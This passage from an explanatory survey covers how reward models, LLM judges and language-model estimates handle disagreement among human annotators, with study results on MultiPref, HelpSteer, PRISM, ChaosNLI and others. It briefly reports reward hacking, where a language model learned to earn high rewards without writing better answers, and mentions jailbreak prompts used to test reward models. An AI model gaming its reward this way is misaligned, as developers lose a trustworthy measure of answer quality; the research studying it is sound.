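Predicting a range can also make a reward model less likely to favor harmful answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues used an Anthropic dataset in which people judged half the pairs of answers by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, without giving the reward model that information. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot give a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher than a safe one 25% of the time. A distributional model that compared average rewards did worse, at 32%. When the researchers instead scored each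 answer by the low end of its predicted range, the rate fell to 13%, and accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. People in this experiment judged answers under two known instructions, so it doesn't show that the method would protect a minority of annotators.

Fang and colleagues add two labels for each answer, recording whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and a high one. If 84% of people would place an answer above a low threshold of 0 and 50% would place it above a high threshold of 1, its quality must have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Among models trained on MultiPref, the best version scored 82% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, compared with 72% for Bradley–Terry trained on shares.

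But the extra labels came from another reward model or from language models, not from people. Some of the gain may therefore come from copying a stronger model's judgement, and a single score from a model doesn't record how people would differ. A more practical reason to avoid majority labels is that, in the same study, training the reward model on them soon made the language model's answers worse during reinforcement learning. The language model learned to earn high rewards without writing better answers. The researchers measured this with a separate reward model, so the result still needs checking with human judges.

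### Language models as judges

Developers also use language models as judges to compare answers, often to score other models on a benchmark. Zhang and colleagues tested a widely used prompt for these judges on the same two datasets. The table shows how often the judge named a winner instead of calling a tie.

| Human judgements | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on the better answer | 73% | 65% |
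| Mostly called a tie | 43% | 52% |
| Diverged | 74% | 57% |
| Diverged sharply | 76% | 65% |

On MultiPref, the judge picked a winner as often when annotators disagreed as when they agreed. On HelpSteer2, it picked a winner less often overall when annotators disagreed, but not when they disagreed sharply.

When people disagreed about whether a chatbot should comply with a request or refuse it, the judge also tended to favour compliance, preferring the complying answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. A model designed to refuse whenever some users would object to compliance will therefore lose points for following that policy.

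Zhang and colleagues used their distributional model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. In 21 of them, some models complied and others refused, and the benchmark's judge always scored compliance higher. In six others, a model asked the user to clarify an unclear request, and that model lost in five of the six.

The researchers recommend removing divisive prompts from general benchmarks. This would stop a benchmark from penalising reasonable policies but leave contested requests untested. A developer could test those separately against its own written policy.

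### Whether the recorded preferences are genuine

Everything so far assumes that people's choices express preferences. Two position papers from 2026 draw opposite lessons from disagreement in this kind of data.

Xu, Santosh and Plank (2026) argue in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* that human label variation should be preserved as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck* in German) because it embodies the plurality of human values, whether or not it also improves a model. Language models now influence people's decisions and political beliefs, so a dataset that removes these differences can affect society as well as a model's accuracy.

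The argument from pluralism is strongest for disagreements about values, such as when a chatbot should refuse a request. Much of the disagreement that Zhang and colleagues found was about length and format. A chatbot should still respect those tastes, but more to serve its users well than for the sake of pluralism.

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that projects should first check whether annotators' responses are preferences at all. They draw on sixty years of survey research showing that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, or form an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. Neither a better method of combining such answers nor a personal reward model built from them would recover a genuine preference, because the annotator had none.

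The two papers conflict most directly over words such as "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Xu, Santosh and Plank treat people who weigh accuracy and empathy differently as expressing different values. Ghafouri and colleagues think annotators who understand "helpful" differently have answered different questions, so the project should clarify the question. This is again the choice between descriptive and prescriptive guidelines, which depends on the project's purpose.

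Ghafouri and colleagues support their case with two datasets. In one, PRISM, people scored chatbot answers from 1 to 100. They found 136 pairs of very similar prompts where the same person's scores for the answers were at least 15 points apart. But only 65 of these pairs had identical answers, so many of the score differences may have been reasonable.

They then examined 44 cases in which the prompt, answer and model were the same. One person had scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as showing no real preference and 14 as preferences formed on the spot. They had selected all 44 for being inconsistent, so these figures do not show how common either problem is. All 25 cases without a preference involved greetings, thanks or factual questions rather than values, although the researchers argue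 that the problem is common in value judgements. PRISM also shows people several answers at a time, so a greeting might score 100 beside poor answers and 10 beside excellent ones.

The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful a prompt is, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent in meaning. The two ratings a person gave to a pair were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and a reworded version 0. These results are better evidence that wording matters, but they come from only three pairs, and one researcher decided which prompts were equivalent.

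Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgement on harm for 18.6% of the prompts. Annotators with below-median inconsistency also rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the rest. The study measured inconsistency by how much a person's ratings vary across different prompts on the same theme, adjusted for how that person uses the scale. Prompts on one theme can differ greatly in harm, so somebody who distinguishes mild requests from serious ones could count as inconsistent, and removing such people might make the labels worse. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know whether filtering would improve a reward model.

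Repeating the same comparison is a cleaner test. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer again 73.9% of the time when they had first called it "much better", and 58.6% of the time when they had called it "slightly better". The remaining cases include switches to "about the same" as well as reversals. The sample is very small, but it suggests that slight preferences are much less informative than strong ones. The researchers tested their models only on the "much better" choices.

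An unstable choice can still be informative. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses A on 75% of occasions has a weak preference that a model can reasonably learn. Xu, Santosh and Plank accept that separating errors from legitimate variation remains difficult. A project can act on both papers' concerns if it keeps each annotator's choices and asks some of the questions again. It can then give less weight to answers that change and preserve disagreement between annotators whose answers stay the same.

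### What developers collect and release

Published practice still favours agreement among annotators. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an NVIDIA dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons, built with over 6,400 annotators. Three to five people judged each pair of answers on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. NVIDIA kept the three judgements that agreed most and averaged them. It dropped the pair if even those three were more than two points apart, reasoning that the task was too subjective or that annotators had missed something.

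Suppose five people give scores of 3, 2, 2, −2 and −3. The procedure keeps 3, 2 and 2 and records a score of 2, meaning that the second answer is better. It discards the scores of the two people who clearly preferred the first answer, so the remaining judgements look nearly unanimous. The published agreement is 0.89, measured with a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Wang and colleagues attribute this figure partly to the filtering, and also to strict recruitment and quality control. The equivalent figure for the earlier HelpSteer2 data was 0.88 after filtering, while Zhang and colleagues calculated 0.39 from all the annotations. These two figures are not strictly comparable, because Zhang and colleagues inferred preferences from separate scores for each answer.

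Other projects also force a decision. The annotators in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) could not declare a tie, and the project took a majority vote among at least three of them. To qualify, annotators had to match at least 80% of a set of reference labels. Many projects collect only one judgement per pair, so nobody can see which pairs people would disagree on. *ResponseRank* (2025) imitated this typical practice by drawing one of MultiPref's four judgements for each pair at random.

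It is hard to know how the largest developers handle disagreement. Xu, Santosh and Plank cite an analysis which found that reports on major models virtually stopped describing annotators' backgrounds and training after 2022. They call on developers to release individual preferences, and several datasets now include them.

| Dataset | What each person recorded | Who judged each set of answers |
|---|---|---|
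| MultiPref | Preferred answer and strength, with ties allowed | Two experts and two crowd workers |
| HelpSteer2 (updated release) | Score from 1 to 5 for each answer | Three to five annotators |
| PRISM | Score from 1 to 100 for each answer | The person who wrote the prompt |
| Community Alignment | Best of four answers | The person who wrote the prompt |
| CoVal | Ranking of four answers, and ratings of criteria for a good answer | About 17 people per prompt |

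According to *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026), PRISM and Community Alignment record extensive information about their users, which helps in studying personal preferences. But when people judge answers to their own prompts, a difference between two users' judgments may come from what they asked. MultiPref has several people judge the same answers, which makes disagreement easier to measure. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced Community Alignment, cautions that a model that can represent diverse preferences will not necessarily satisfy all of them.

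For OpenAI's *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank answers to contested prompts and to rate criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10. Participants could also write their own criteria. The full version keeps criteria that conflict. For a question about polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is that the model should avoid religious commentary, and another is that it should explain the Islamic context. A shorter version keeps up to four compatible, highly rated criteria per prompt. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that this version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

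In a follow-up with new answers, scores from either version predicted an individual's choice between two answers a little over 60% of the time, and matched the crowd's average ranking on about 75% of pairs. The two versions ranked answers almost identically, but the conflicting criteria may still matter, because the full version's score averages everyone's ratings and opposing views partly cancel out.

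OpenAI also uses public input to revise its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, but the company decides which views to follow. In August 2025, it reported that it had collected views from over 1,000 people, adopted some of the changes they suggested, postponed others and rejected some on principle or because they were not feasible.

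## Using language models to predict how people would disagree

Few projects can afford the 100 labels per item that ChaosNLI has. A cheaper option is to have a language model predict how people's labels for an item would split. The model is usually given only the item and the guidelines, whereas the LeWiDi-2025 systems could use each annotator's past labels.

### Three ways to ask

Suppose a project wants an estimate for comment 2, which 40% of annotators called toxic. It can ask a language model what percentage of annotators would call the comment toxic. It can also ask the model for a label many times and count the answers, which vary because the model's output is partly random. In persona prompting, the project describes a person to the model, for example by age, gender and politics, asks how that person would label the comment, and repeats this for many different descriptions.

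Asking a model the same question repeatedly shows how uncertain the model is, which may differ from how divided people are. If the prompt asks for the most likely label, a model that correctly predicts that 60% of people would say "not toxic" should answer "not toxic" every time. The estimated share of "toxic" labels would then be 0%.

Ni and colleagues compared asking a model to state percentages with sampling ten answers from it. They tested 60 setups, combining these two methods with five model sizes (8 to 671 billion parameters), three kinds of reasoning, and prompts with or without five worked examples. Their five datasets covered hate speech, chatbot preferences and three kinds of emotion (positive, negative and ambiguous). From each dataset they took 1,000 random items and 200 divided ones, on which at least a third of annotators had chosen the less common label.

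The model's stated percentages ranked items by disagreement better than its sampled answers did in 95% of 120 matched comparisons. On items that divided annotators, the stated percentages were closer to the annotators' actual shares in 98% of comparisons. Sampled answers usually predicted the majority label better, but the sampling prompt had asked for that label. A prompt that asked for one person's label might have improved the sampling results.

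Newer models also do poorly at predicting disagreement when their answers are sampled repeatedly. For 2,000 GoEmotions posts, *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) collected 40 answers per post from GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. The correlation between the entropy of a model's answers and the entropy of the annotators' labels was 0.20 to 0.24. A small RoBERTa model trained on GoEmotions labels reached 0.47. The language models did best on emotions that people name openly, such as gratitude, and worst on those that depend on context, such as realisation.

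Probabilities from 2026 models look more useful. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, asked GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B for the probability of each category. On news sentences that five people had labelled as fact, opinion or a mixture, the distance between Claude Sonnet 5's probabilities and the share of annotators choosing each category was 0.13, compared with 0.26 for its top answer. On hate speech, the distances were 0.18 and 0.23. The other two models' probabilities were also closer than their top answers, but a single answer is a weak baseline because it cannot match the annotators' shares when they disagree.

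### Whether reasoning helps

Ni and colleagues compared five conventional chat models (Tulu 3.1 8B, two sizes of Qwen2.5, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3) with DeepSeek-R1 and four smaller models distilled from R1, meaning trained on its outputs. R1's developers trained it by reinforcement learning on verifiable answers, which rewards a model for correctly solving problems that software can check, such as mathematics and code.

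The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between the stated percentage and the annotators' share on divided items. Each figure is an average over the five datasets and five model sizes.

| Model | No examples in the prompt | Five examples |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional, answering at once | 26 | 24 |
| Conventional, writing out its reasoning first | 21 | 24 |
| Reasoning models | 25 | 26 |

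Written reasoning helped the conventional models, mainly when the prompt had no examples. The reasoning models were closer to the annotators' shares in 18% of 50 comparisons with conventional models, and making them reason for longer did not clearly help. On random items, where people mostly agree, the reasoning models were closer in 62% of comparisons.

None of these averages is good. The minority share on every divided item was between a third and a half, so always answering 50% would give a gap of at most 17 points. The models therefore often predicted agreement where people were split.

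Ni and colleagues suggest that training on problems with a single correct answer makes a model favour one confident answer. They read 40 cases in which DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and DeepSeek-V3, a conventional one, gave very different predictions. In 85% of them, R1 focused on the guidelines and treated them as if everyone would apply them in the same way, while V3 took people's different backgrounds into account. This fits the explanation but does not prove it, because they chose cases where the models differed and did not vary the training.

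Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, saw a similar change when they turned on reasoning mode in several models. The models shifted from estimating how many people would find a comment toxic towards deciding whether it met a definition of toxicity. This made the estimates better or worse depending on whether the model's earlier estimates had been too high or too low.

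Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, gave models each other's reasoning to separate the effect of the reasoning text from that of the model using it. They used seven open models: Qwen3-30B-Thinking, two distillations of DeepSeek-R1, Olmo-3-32B-Think, GLM-Z1-32B, Seed-OSS-36B and gpt-oss-20b. Each model read the reasoning about a ChaosNLI item, and they recorded the probability it then gave each answer.

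The choice of reasoning text explained about 99% of the variation in accuracy. On one of the entailment collections, it explained only 18% when models had read the first seven-tenths of the text, so most of the effect came near the end, where reasoning usually states its conclusion. The choice of model explained 68% to 83% of the variation in distance from the annotators' shares, depending on the task.

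Reasoning did bring nearly every model's distribution closer to the annotators' shares, but which model had written the reasoning mattered little. These results are consistent with Ni and colleagues', because Chen and colleagues compared each reasoning model with itself before and after reasoning. A reasoning model can improve in this way and still do worse than a conventional one.

### Small models trained on human labels

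Ni and colleagues also trained two much smaller models, ModernBERT-large and DeBERTa-v3-large, to predict the share of annotators who chose each label. These needed 1,250 to 2,000 training items per task, each with at least four labels. The table compares the better of the two with the best of the 30 setups in which a language model wrote a percentage.

| Dataset | Variance correlation, random items: small model | Language model | Gap on divided items: small model | Language model |
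|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.55 | 0.46 | 25 points | 17 points |
| Positive emotion | 0.34 | 0.27 | 15 | 18 |
| Negative emotion | 0.53 | 0.44 | 15 | 16 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 0.29 | 0.18 | 14 | 16 |
| Chatbot preference | 0.02 | 0.23 | 9 | 18 |

The small models did better than the language models on all three emotion tasks, even though the language models had the advantage of being scored on the best of 30 setups. On chatbot preferences, the small models could barely tell which pairs divide people. Their gap on divided pairs was small, but a model that predicted about 50% every time would do as well. A project that already has several thousand labels, with a few per item, should therefore try a small model first and compare it with a language model on both measures.

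### Describing a person in the prompt

Persona prompting can work only if the traits in the description help predict how the person labels. *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (Hu and Collier, 2024) tested this with a linear regression on ten datasets covering toxicity, politeness, irony and similar judgements. Annotators' recorded traits explained 0.5% to 10.6% of the variation in labels, though a regression that allowed traits to interact might explain somewhat more. The highest figure came from Kumar and colleagues' toxicity data, which include attitudes and media habits as well as demographics. By comparison, such traits explained 72% of the variation in how people voted in the 2012 US presidential election.

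They then gave annotators' traits, as personas, to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and four models from the Llama 2 and Tulu 2 families. On the toxicity data, personas reduced Llama-2-70b's average error from 1.51 to 1.01 points on a five-point scale but raised GPT-4's from 0.87 to 0.90. On irony, personas raised GPT-4's F1 from 52 to 58. All these models date from 2023, but Lo and colleagues' more recent test of Llama 3.1 also had mixed results.

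More detailed descriptions of people do not necessarily make a model's answers more varied. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) describes an attempt to imitate individual experts by giving models the experts' profiles, including their writing and doctoral dissertations. The answers varied little between imitated experts and much more between models from different companies, but differences between models are not a substitute for differences between people.

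Models can instead learn from a person's own answers. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* tested whether models could reproduce individual annotators' labels and written explanations, using VariErr NLI and the paraphrase data from LeWiDi-2025. The researchers either put 50 of an annotator's past answers in the prompt or trained a separate adapter for each annotator on all of that person's training answers. They then trained the adapters further to prefer the annotator's own response to another annotator's response with the same or nearly the same label.

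On VariErr, Qwen3-4B matched the annotator's label 47% of the time with no history, 54% with 50 examples and 64% with an adapter. The extra training, which was meant to improve the explanations, left accuracy almost unchanged at 63%. Llama-3.2-3B showed the same pattern at lower accuracy.

The explanations were harder to reproduce. Another language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was used to identify which of a dataset's four annotators each of Qwen3-4B's answers was imitating. After the extra training, it was right 33% of the time on VariErr and 56% on paraphrases, compared with 25% by chance. Even real explanations are hard to attribute individually. A classifier identified the author of a single VariErr answer 57% of the time, but with a group of 50 answers by the same person it was right 96% of the time. A generated explanation may therefore reflect an annotator's general habits without giving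 that person's reason for a particular label. The method also needs hundreds of answers from each person and, according to the paper, their consent.

### How many human labels an estimate is worth

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, express a model's accuracy as the number of human labels that would give an equally good estimate. By the standard-error formula given earlier, k labels estimate a true share p with an average squared error of p(1 − p)/k. For a yes-or-no question, a model's estimates q are therefore worth

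average of p(1 − p) / average of (q − p)²

human labels per item. The researchers asked 32 models for one label each and used the share of models choosing each answer as the estimate. On three ChaosNLI tasks, the 32 models were worth 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 human labels. On 1,000 comments with at least 50 toxicity labels each, a different set of 32 was worth 1.5. The models tend to make the same mistakes, so adding more of them helps little. By the researchers' projection, an unlimited number of similar models would be worth only 2.4 to 4.0 labels on ChaosNLI.

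Asking one model for a percentage can do as well. Amin and colleagues took 120 comments, each rated by at least 50 members of a group, and asked GPT models what percentage of the group would find each comment toxic. For women, one estimate was about as accurate as the labels of three to five women. The models also did better than people who guessed the percentage, partly because those people underestimated how many would object.

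A prediction as accurate as an estimate from three to five labels is useful when the alternative is one label. But, as shown earlier, even an estimate from five labels is typically off by 22 percentage points when the true share is 40%.

Estimates were worse for narrower and less common groups. On DICES, GPT-OSS-120B's error rose as the researchers specified more traits. Part of this rise may come from the human data, since narrow groups have few raters. But on the toxicity comments, people were better than most models at predicting how men's and non-binary people's reactions would differ. The models are therefore least reliable for some of the groups that are hardest to recruit.

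### Checking a model's estimates

A project can check a model on a random sample of its own items, which is safer than using a public dataset that the model may have seen in training. Suppose it collects 20 labels for each of 100 comments. If s is the share of m annotators who chose "toxic", the model's average squared error is

average of [(q − s)² − s(1 − s)/(m − 1)]

The second term removes the sampling error in the human share. Suppose each comment has 20 labels, the average of (q − s)² is 0.05 and the average of s(1 − s) is 0.19. The sampling error is 0.19/19 = 0.01, which leaves 0.04 as the model's own error. The average of p(1 − p) is 0.19 × 20/19 = 0.20, so the model is worth 0.20/0.04 = 5 human labels. With only five labels per comment and no correction, the same model would appear to be worth 2.5.

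The project should also compare the model with a constant guess. If the true shares average 40% and have a standard deviation of 20 points, always answering 40% also has a squared error of 0.04. The model would be no more accurate than this guess, but it might still rank comments by disagreement, and variance correlation would show whether it does. If the sample has enough annotators from each group, the project should repeat the check for each group.

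A sample of human labels can also correct the model's estimates. Inoshita and colleagues adjusted each emotion's predicted rate to fit human data. This adjustment reduced the distance between the predictions and annotators' shares by 12% to 14% for three models, but made Qwen3-8B's predictions slightly worse.

Averages are easier to correct than estimates for single items. Suppose a model's estimates average 45% over 10,000 comments. On a random 200 of them, the model averages 47% and people average 40%, so the corrected average for all 10,000 is 45 − (47 − 40) = 38%. Wang and Li used related methods to estimate how labels differ between sources, such as hate speech on Twitter and Reddit. Across three datasets and three models, the best of their methods had 8% to 21% less error than using the same human labels alone. Without the correction, a model's probabilities worked better than its top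 answers in five of nine cases, about what would be expected by chance.

### Where to send the human annotators

The evidence best supports using a model's estimates to decide which items need more human labels. Wrongly flagging an item only means collecting a few extra labels, so the estimates are useful even if they correlate only moderately with human disagreement. A project could collect one or two labels for most comments and ten for those where the model predicts that between 30% and 70% of annotators would apply the label.

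Other signals can help find such items. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, GPT 5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled 825 utterances that experts had also labelled. The more the models disagreed, the less accurate their majority answer was. Disagreement among models can therefore identify difficult items, but people may or may not disagree on those items. According to *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), Gemini 3 wrote longer reasoning about items on which people were less certain (correlation 0.50).

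All these signals miss some disagreement, often on the most disputed items, as *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* found. The project should therefore also collect extra labels for a random sample of items the model did not flag. If people disagree on many of those, the cut-off is too strict or the model is unsuitable.

The same evidence is a reason not to replace a varied group of annotators with a language model. Thirty-two models together are only as useful as a few people, personas add little variety, and estimates are weakest for some small groups. None of these studies tested the most capable models released in late 2026, which may do better. But Amin and colleagues, who make the strongest case for model estimates, also point out that some decisions require the people affected to take part, however accurately a model predicts their views.
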